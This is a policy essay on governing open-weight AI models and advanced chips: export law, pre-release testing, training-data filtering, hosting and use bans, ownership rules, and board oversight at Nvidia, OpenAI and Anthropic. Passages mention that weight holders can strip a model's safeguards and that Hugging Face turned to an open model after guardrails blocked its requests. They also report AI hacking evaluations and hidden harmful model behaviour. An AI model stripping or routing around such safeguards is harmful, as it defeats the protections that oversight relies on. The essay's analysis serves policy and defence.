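American export law doesn't cover most published files. The EAR exclude published unclassified software and technology. Material counts as published when someone makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. BIS could not require an engineer in Texas to get a licence before sending GLM-5.2 to a colleague in Shanghai, although sanctions or other laws might still apply to some recipients.

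Leaked weights are a harder case. After LLaMA leaked in March 2023, anyone could download it, but Meta's licence restricted redistribution, so a lawyer could argue that nobody had "published" it in the legal sense. BIS would gain little from winning that argument once thousands of people had copies.

BIS could try to narrow the exclusion, as the government did for encryption in the 1990s. At the start of that decade the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators examined for three years whether he had broken export laws, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Because the government did not restrict printed books in the same way, PGP's supporters printed the source code of a later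 version, scanned the pages in Europe and rebuilt the program there.

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley when the dispute began, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the licence requirement unconstitutionally restrained speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the rules, and it accepted that national security could sometimes outweigh the right to publish.

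The analogy between source code and weights is only partly convincing. Programmers write source code that others can read to learn how a method works. Nobody writes weights by hand, and nobody can read a trillion numbers and say what the model will do. In this respect, weights are more like object code, which the judges in Bernstein's case left out of their ruling. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and publishing them is a normal way to report a result. American courts have not settled whether publishing weights is protected speech.

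The encryption rules also cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners, because it was available abroad. An American rule on publishing weights would have the same problem, since it wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai. But a trillion-weight model needs expensive chips to run, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary computer. Governments therefore have some influence over the use of such models that they never had over the use of encryption.

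### Testing and delay before release

A developer has the most control just before it publishes. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It had already acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them.

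Two weeks gives defenders little time. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux and other widely used software. Somebody has to write and test a fix for each flaw, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models matched the hacking ability of the best closed models after four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to a new closed model therefore have a few months to prepare for an open model of similar ability, if the gap doesn't shrink further.

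Outside testers can also examine a model before its weights are released, but they may have no power to delay the release. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while it was available only through Moonshot's own service. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Moonshot then released the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

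Chinese officials could have stopped the release, and their draft licences would give them a formal way to stop later ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for "security and controllability" in the same July speech. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

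Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a developer may do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text, and the others on versions filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

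The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms on a list, which another language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents had too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then checks the remaining 8% and rejects those that seem dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first stage had flagged.

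The researchers tested the filtered models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, in which the model can't compare a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models largely resisted this, withstanding more than ten times as much of it as models with safeguards added after their initial training.

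That is a strong result compared with earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, and the researchers say that someone able to do a little retraining could probably do much more. They think good training material might be harder to obtain than computing power, since the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences the researchers tried held against every attack. The models were small by current standards, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work on a model a hundred times larger.

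Filtering training data should work best for specialised knowledge that appears in few documents, and seems much less suited to limiting hacking ability. Programmers and hackers both need to find flaws in code, so a developer could hardly remove the relevant text without making the model worse at programming. The developer also has to be willing to limit what the model knows. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding flaws, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested.

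### Licences, hosting sites and bans on use

A licence can forbid certain uses of published weights, but it mainly affects companies that worry about being sued. Criminals can ignore it, as the people who passed LLaMA around did. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, since no person writes them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer can impose such terms on its next model but would have trouble changing the terms for people who already have the current one.

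Governments could press hosting sites to remove a model. Hugging Face, an American company, is the best-known site for open models, but Kimi K3's page there links to ModelScope, a Chinese equivalent. Removing a model from one site would deter casual users, though the file would still be easy to find elsewhere.

Companies that host open models are a more useful target. Few people own a server with eight H200s, so many use these models through one of these companies. In mid-2026, according to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. A government could require hosting companies to check their customers, watch for attacks and block dangerous requests. A hacker could avoid these checks by running the model on a rented server, at some extra cost and trouble.

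A ban on using a model is easier to enforce on government agencies than on the public. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the two House committees proposed broader restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

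Even companies that want to comply may not know which models they use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with government funding, and found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen also recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. This would help honest suppliers and their customers, but a supplier could rename a model and leave it off the list.

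These bans can reduce American dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden faults in important systems, but they do not stop an attacker from using the same models against those systems.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Since an attacker can keep a published model, defenders have to reduce the harm it can do. Against hacking, they mostly do this by fixing flaws faster and limiting how far an intruder can get. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. In biology, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures work whether the attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or no model at all, but they cost money, and small organisations are often slow to adopt them.

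Defenders use open models too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. In July 2026 Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM and other companies. According to Shivam, the alliance argues that security teams need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Nvidia would also sell more chips if security teams ran their own models, but the Hugging Face case is a good example of the need for such models.

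### How much risk a release adds

Most people on both sides of the argument over open weights accept that someone will misuse them. They disagree about how much harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, published a report on this question, comparing open models with closed ones and with existing sources such as the internet. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

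The evidence on hacking has changed since then. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 using a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches show that open models are useful to criminals, although the attacker might have succeeded with other tools. The committees also report that, according to an American developer, Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

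The added risk from releasing a model depends heavily on what it is compared with. If GLM-5.2 is already public, a slightly better open model adds little, so its developer can truthfully say that the release makes almost no difference. But ten developers could each say this in turn, and after ten small steps the public would have a far more dangerous model than before. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities instead of only by how far behind they are. That avoids the problem of many small steps, but it could also lead a government to restrict a release that adds no risk because an equally capable model is already available.

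The benefits of open weights are easier to observe. AISI says that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and neither the developer nor a government can switch the model off, as the US government did with Fable. Open models are also cheap, which helps attackers as much as anyone else. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI about $6 a task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about $15.

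American businesses already rely on these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one would take six months. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything.

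The House chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is a reasonable warning about cost, but a downloaded model does not have to connect to its developer. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their warning that a model may have harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss is stronger, because users can't check for it by reading the weights.

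The chairmen don't want to end the publication of weights, and one of their main recommendations is a national effort to build American open models that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. This would reduce dependence on China, but a hacker can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. It would reduce misuse only if American developers filtered and tested their models more carefully and people chose those models over alternatives built with less care.

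Releasing a dangerous model too early is also a worse mistake than delaying a harmless one. Officials and developers can't withdraw a model after its release, whereas a two-month delay only makes users wait two months. This supports longer testing for the first open model to reach a new level of hacking or biological ability, but it is a much weaker reason to delay a model that only matches one already available.

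## Company ownership and governance as safeguards

A company can withhold a chip or model only until it ships or publishes it, so it matters who owns the company and who can overrule its managers. American chip rules use ownership to decide which buyers need a licence. Some sellers and developers say their boards, committees and trusts restrain what they sell or release.

### Headquarters as a test of the buyer

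The chip rules depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains. A seller can apply this test without knowing what the buyer plans to do with the chips, and the test still covers a Chinese company's subsidiary that has a Malaysian name and Malaysian directors.

A test based on where a company's parent is headquartered can miss Chinese ownership when no single owner holds a large enough stake to count as a parent. If ten Chinese funds each own 10% of a company headquartered in Singapore, none of them is its parent, so the test treats the company as Singaporean. A buyer can also hide its parent behind a shell company registered to a nominee.

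BIS has started to look beyond a company's parent. Under the November 2026 rule on renting, sellers have to find out whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight read this as extending "ultimate parent" to include control. Control is closer to what BIS cares about, but it can depend on a private agreement that a share register doesn't record.

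The test can also restrict companies from friendly countries. The same rule requires a licence before a factory hands over certain advanced chips, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

Buyers with an American parent are exempt from the new licences for Malaysia and the other four countries. But American ownership is weak evidence of where the chips will go. Hao Global was a Houston company, Greg Lui's company was near Los Angeles, and two of the people charged in the Super Micro case worked for an American server maker. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about enforcement, since American investigators can search an office in Houston.

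### Manus

Manus, a start-up whose AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, was founded in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, but the move did not free it from the Chinese government's control. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that it raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices in July and moved to Singapore without seeking Beijing's approval. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, re-incorporated there. These changes got round American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on moving technology and capital abroad. In December Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion.

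China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. In March officials summoned the two co-founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale. Manus's staff were already working in Meta's Singapore offices, and it was unclear how Beijing would enforce an order about a Singaporean company.

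In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other earlier shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta. The company announced its independence on 1 September and was soon hiring people to build products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Its two founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that Manus raised more than $500 million in October from investors including Tencent.

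Beijing probably got its way because the founders were within its reach, whatever its legal power over Butterfly Effect. The American test would not have classed Manus as Chinese at any point after July 2025, even though the Chinese government could decide who owned it. A chip seller applying the test would have classed Manus as Singaporean after the move and as American under Meta. It is presumably Singaporean again, provided no Chinese investor holds enough of it to be its parent.

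Manus is a minor concern for chip controls because it runs its agents on other companies' models and doesn't train its own. But a company that does train models could relocate in the same way. In Singapore, the country rule would now require it to get a licence for its chips, but in Japan it would face only the headquarters test and the limit on computing supplied to Chinese companies.

Lawyers quoted by Business Standard suggest looking beyond where a company is headquartered. Carl Li of the Chinese firm Zhong Lun lists the origin of the technology, the location of research, the founders' nationality and the company's history in China. These factors are harder to change than a headquarters. An official reviewing one acquisition can weigh them all, but a server maker can't do that for thousands of customers. A rule based on founders' nationality would also affect many people who have left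 China permanently.

China's draft export rules would require a licence when a foreign owner gains control of listed technology developed in China. ChinaTalk concludes that moving the company abroad first would not avoid the requirement.

### The half-ownership rule

A separate ownership test applies to companies on the Entity List. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not a subsidiary that was "legally distinct" from it. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS explained that this let a listed company buy through a new foreign company, then create another once BIS had listed the first.

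BIS therefore adopted the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. A foreign company became subject to Entity List restrictions automatically if listed companies owned at least 50% of it. BIS applied the same standard to companies owned by listed military end users or by certain people under sanctions. The Treasury has long used a 50% test for its own sanctions.

The calculation adds stakes together and applies at each level of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, the holding company counts as restricted, and so does anything the holding company owns half of.

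| Who owns the foreign buyer | Listed companies' economic share | Covered automatically? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two listed companies, with 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A holding company with 50%, itself half owned by a listed company | 25% | Yes |
| A holding company with 100%, itself 49% owned by a listed company | 49% | No |
| A listed company with 40% and the power to choose the board | 40% | No |

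If a listed company sits above a chain of four companies, each half-owned by the one above it, the last is restricted even though the listed company's economic share is only 0.5^4, or about 6%. A 49% stake at the top leaves every company below it outside the automatic rule, so someone setting up a front would choose 49%. BIS treats large minority stakes and shared directors as red flags that the seller must still investigate, and BIS has invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

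Sellers face strict liability under the rule, so a seller who ships to a half-owned company without a licence has broken the law even if the buyer's papers were false. A seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer, but not how much, must find out, apply for a licence or identify an exception that applies. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to check ownership, but also a reason to drop honest customers in places where ownership records are poor. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that such broad controls, imposed by the United States alone, would restrict legitimate trade and help foreign competitors.

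The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, Washington agreed to the pause in exchange for China suspending its export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the two countries' trade truce expires. As of early December, the rule is not in force, and National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining tool.

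BIS meanwhile has to name affiliates one at a time, as it did in November when it listed six companies along with Megaspeed. A new company that Megaspeed created tomorrow would not be on the list. Selling to it could still be illegal, because the general rules forbid a sale when the seller has reason to know that a company is a front for a listed one, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out. But investigators would then have to show that the seller had reason to know.

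Even in force, the rule would leave some gaps. It excludes companies in the United States, so it would not cover an American subsidiary of a listed Chinese server maker. It also does not use the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent. And ownership matters little if a buyer is willing to break the law for money. The pass-through company in the Super Micro case needed only a customer in China and false records, so it would have been just as useful to the alleged smugglers whether or not it had Chinese owners.

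### Nvidia's checks on its own customers

A seller can refuse a customer it could legally supply, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The refusal had limited effect. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the imports continued after Nvidia said it had cut the company off.

Sales also give a company a reason not to inspect its customers too closely. The Nvidia staff who inspected Megaspeed worked for a company that earned money from Megaspeed's orders. The conflict of interest is strongest for whoever manages the account. Even if all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports had come in one year and all the money had gone to Nvidia, that would have been about 2% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Nvidia could afford to lose that, but a regional manager whose bonus depended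 on sales in Southeast Asia might be less willing to lose it. Inspectors should therefore not report to the sales team or share its targets.

The incentive would be much larger if China accounted for more of Nvidia's sales than the company admits. Culper Research alleged in May 2026 that over 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue came from China, partly through diversion. Culper is a short seller, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its figure warrants as much caution as Nvidia's denials.

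Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the allegation in a June 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) and asked Nvidia's audit committee whether it had reviewed export compliance since the Super Micro indictment, whether it had used outside auditors, and what records supported the claim of "no evidence" of diversion. These were the right questions for a board, because directors who rely on managers' assurances can't tell a good compliance system from a bad one.

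Nvidia has since created a board committee of independent directors to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's governance committee, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. This should help because the officer can go to directors without the chief executive's permission. But overseeing compliance is different from approving sales, and the directors may be too close to management. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) notes that three of the ten directors joined in 1993, when the company was founded, and a fourth in 1997. One governance professor says directors can remain truly independent for at most eight years.

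Directors also owe shareholders a duty under Delaware law, which governs Nvidia, to make a good-faith effort to monitor the legal risks most important to the business. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court applied this duty to an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. Export compliance looks like a similar risk for a company selling controlled chips. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to monitor it, and Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* links to a report that some have sued Nvidia over its chief executive's alleged ties to a spy. However, such cases usually come after the harm, and any money recovered normally goes to the company.

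### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

In November 2026 [company]'s board used its strongest power, control over who runs the company, and then reversed itself. On 8 November [chief executive] told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife with [name], a former executive at [other company]. The FBI was investigating reports that she had worked for the Chinese government, which denies that she was a spy. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, and the company announced it the next day. On 17 November [chairman] told investors that the directors did not intend to bring him back.

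Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO and announced the decision on the 23rd. Semafor reported that President Trump had dialled into the board meeting to argue for Huang's return. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors but would not say whether he had joined the call. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

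The directors had reason to talk to the government. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that they wanted to know whether Huang was the target of a criminal investigation and whether officials saw him as a security risk. Only the government could answer those questions, and it answered no to both. An independent committee of directors is continuing its own inquiry.

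But the government also pleaded for him. Trump worried that a collapse in Nvidia's value would hurt the economy, and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board over the weekend. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had earlier written a classified warning about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, took no part. Nvidia's shares rose by 31% on the day of the announcement. A director who still had doubts would have had to oppose the president, the vice president and most of the shareholders.

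The episode shows how hard it is for a board to keep out a popular founder, but it is weaker evidence about export compliance. The directors were deciding who should run Nvidia, and nobody has shown that a different chief executive would have stopped more diversion.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later added a business that outsiders could invest in. In October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's power comes mainly from its right to appoint and remove the Group's directors, a right that doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

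Directors of an ordinary company work for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so someone harmed by an AI model can't sue on this ground. The shareholders who sue need at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

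OpenAI accepted stronger terms in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge its restructuring. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. OpenAI also promised to tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance. These terms go further than anything at Nvidia because the Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to delay or halt a release, and officials outside the company can act if it breaks the terms.

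At the restructuring, however, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not be on the Group's board. The Foundation also gets richer as OpenAI's shares rise, and can spend the money on good causes, so even a director who cares only about the mission may see a reason to keep the company growing.

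OpenAI had a reversal similar to Nvidia's. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they lacked the support of the people they needed to run the company.

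### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but in 2023 it set up a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial stake power over the company. According to Fortune, Anthropic confirmed in its 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that the trust elects a majority of the board and that trustees are barred from directly owning Anthropic's shares.

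Through a holding company, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything except those board seats. Because the votes belong to that share, the founders can give away 80% of their wealth in the company, as they have pledged, without losing control. They lose control if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

Public shareholders will therefore be unable to vote out a board for releasing models too slowly or too fast. Whether this protects cautious or careless decisions depends on the trustees and founders. A listing would also let more shareholders sue over the company's public purpose, since owning $2 million of shares would be enough. But a court won't normally overturn an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in the outcome, so directors could lawfully reach very different views about the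 same release.

Both parts of the structure can also change. The trust's powers have no end date, but when Anthropic first described the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent.

| | Nvidia | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a sale or release? | Managers and the board | Managers, the Group's board and the Foundation's safety committee | Managers and the board |
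| Who can enforce the duty? | Shareholders, in court | The Foundation, by replacing directors; some shareholders; two attorneys general | The trust, by replacing the directors it elects; some shareholders |
| Who can change the structure? | The board and shareholders | The company's boards, with notice to Delaware of major changes | Founders on most votes; the trust's powers have their own amendment process |

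None of these arrangements binds anyone outside the company. A reseller can pass on chips that Nvidia would have refused to sell, and a thief can copy Claude's weights without the trustees' permission. Governments can also overrule a company's decisions. The letters of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models it had decided to release, and the White House persuaded Nvidia's board to take back a chief executive it had chosen not to keep.

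### What Mythos shows

The best example of restraint is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. No export rule required this, and Anthropic did it even though customers would have paid for the model and a competitor might have released something similar first.

Self-restraint of this kind has advantages over a licence. A developer learns what its model can do months before officials do, and it can hold the model back everywhere at once, without proving that access is an export or waiting for Congress to legislate. Directors who don't answer mainly to investors can more easily accept the lost sales. An outside regulator may act on a poor understanding of the risk, as Anthropic believed the Commerce Department had done in June.

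It is less certain whether the trust had much influence on that choice. Managers at an ordinary company might have done the same for fear of lawsuits or a public disaster. Z.ai has no such trust, and it still delayed the weights of GLM-5.3. OpenAI limited a release in June when the government asked it to. To credit the trust, we would need a case in which the directors it had chosen stopped managers who wanted to release a model, and no such case is public.

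In 2025, however, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider its safeguards had to stop, and in February 2026 it gave up its promise to pause development if protections fell behind. The trust didn't prevent either change. Anthropic had reasons for both, and the second may have more honestly reflected what one company can do. But a company is most likely to change a limit it sets for itself when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when outsiders most need it to hold.

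### Outside law and outside auditors

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chaired the December hearing on Nvidia, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). People who think they can't can point out that a law binds careless companies as well as careful ones. If only Nvidia turns away a suspect buyer, a server maker may still supply it, whereas an Entity List entry applies to both sellers. Huang lent this argument some support when he told the senators that the US government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to "comply fully" (Global Times, 2026). On that view, a company has no duty to be stricter than the rules.

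But enforcement depends on officials who are willing to use the law, and Nvidia had influence with them too. In late summer 2025 its general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask about the Megaspeed investigation. In the following weeks BIS staff had to send requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, which relies on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether Teter asked for any limits on the investigation. BIS says it enforces the law "by the book". The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its part of the case.

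An outside regulator's independence depends on the people who direct it. Warren told the same hearing that Huang had lobbied successfully against chip restrictions in the previous year's defence bill, and that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares. On the day of the hearing, Trump wrote that if Congress found nothing, it should end its inquiry and let Huang continue expanding Nvidia.

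Outside auditors could help because they can examine a company without having to decide national policy. Listed companies must already pay independent accountants to check their books, on the theory that managers shouldn't audit themselves. An export auditor could match serial numbers with sales records, visit customers chosen at random and read the inspectors' notes. An auditor of an AI developer could check who has access to the weights and whether a promised safeguard exists.

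Super Micro's case is a reason not to rely too heavily on audits. Its accountants resigned in 2024, but their resignation could not stop shipments. One of the auditors the company later sent to the pass-through buyer was allegedly shown pictures of dummy servers. An auditor is more useful if the company can't choose or dismiss it and it must report problems directly to an agency that can delay the next delivery.
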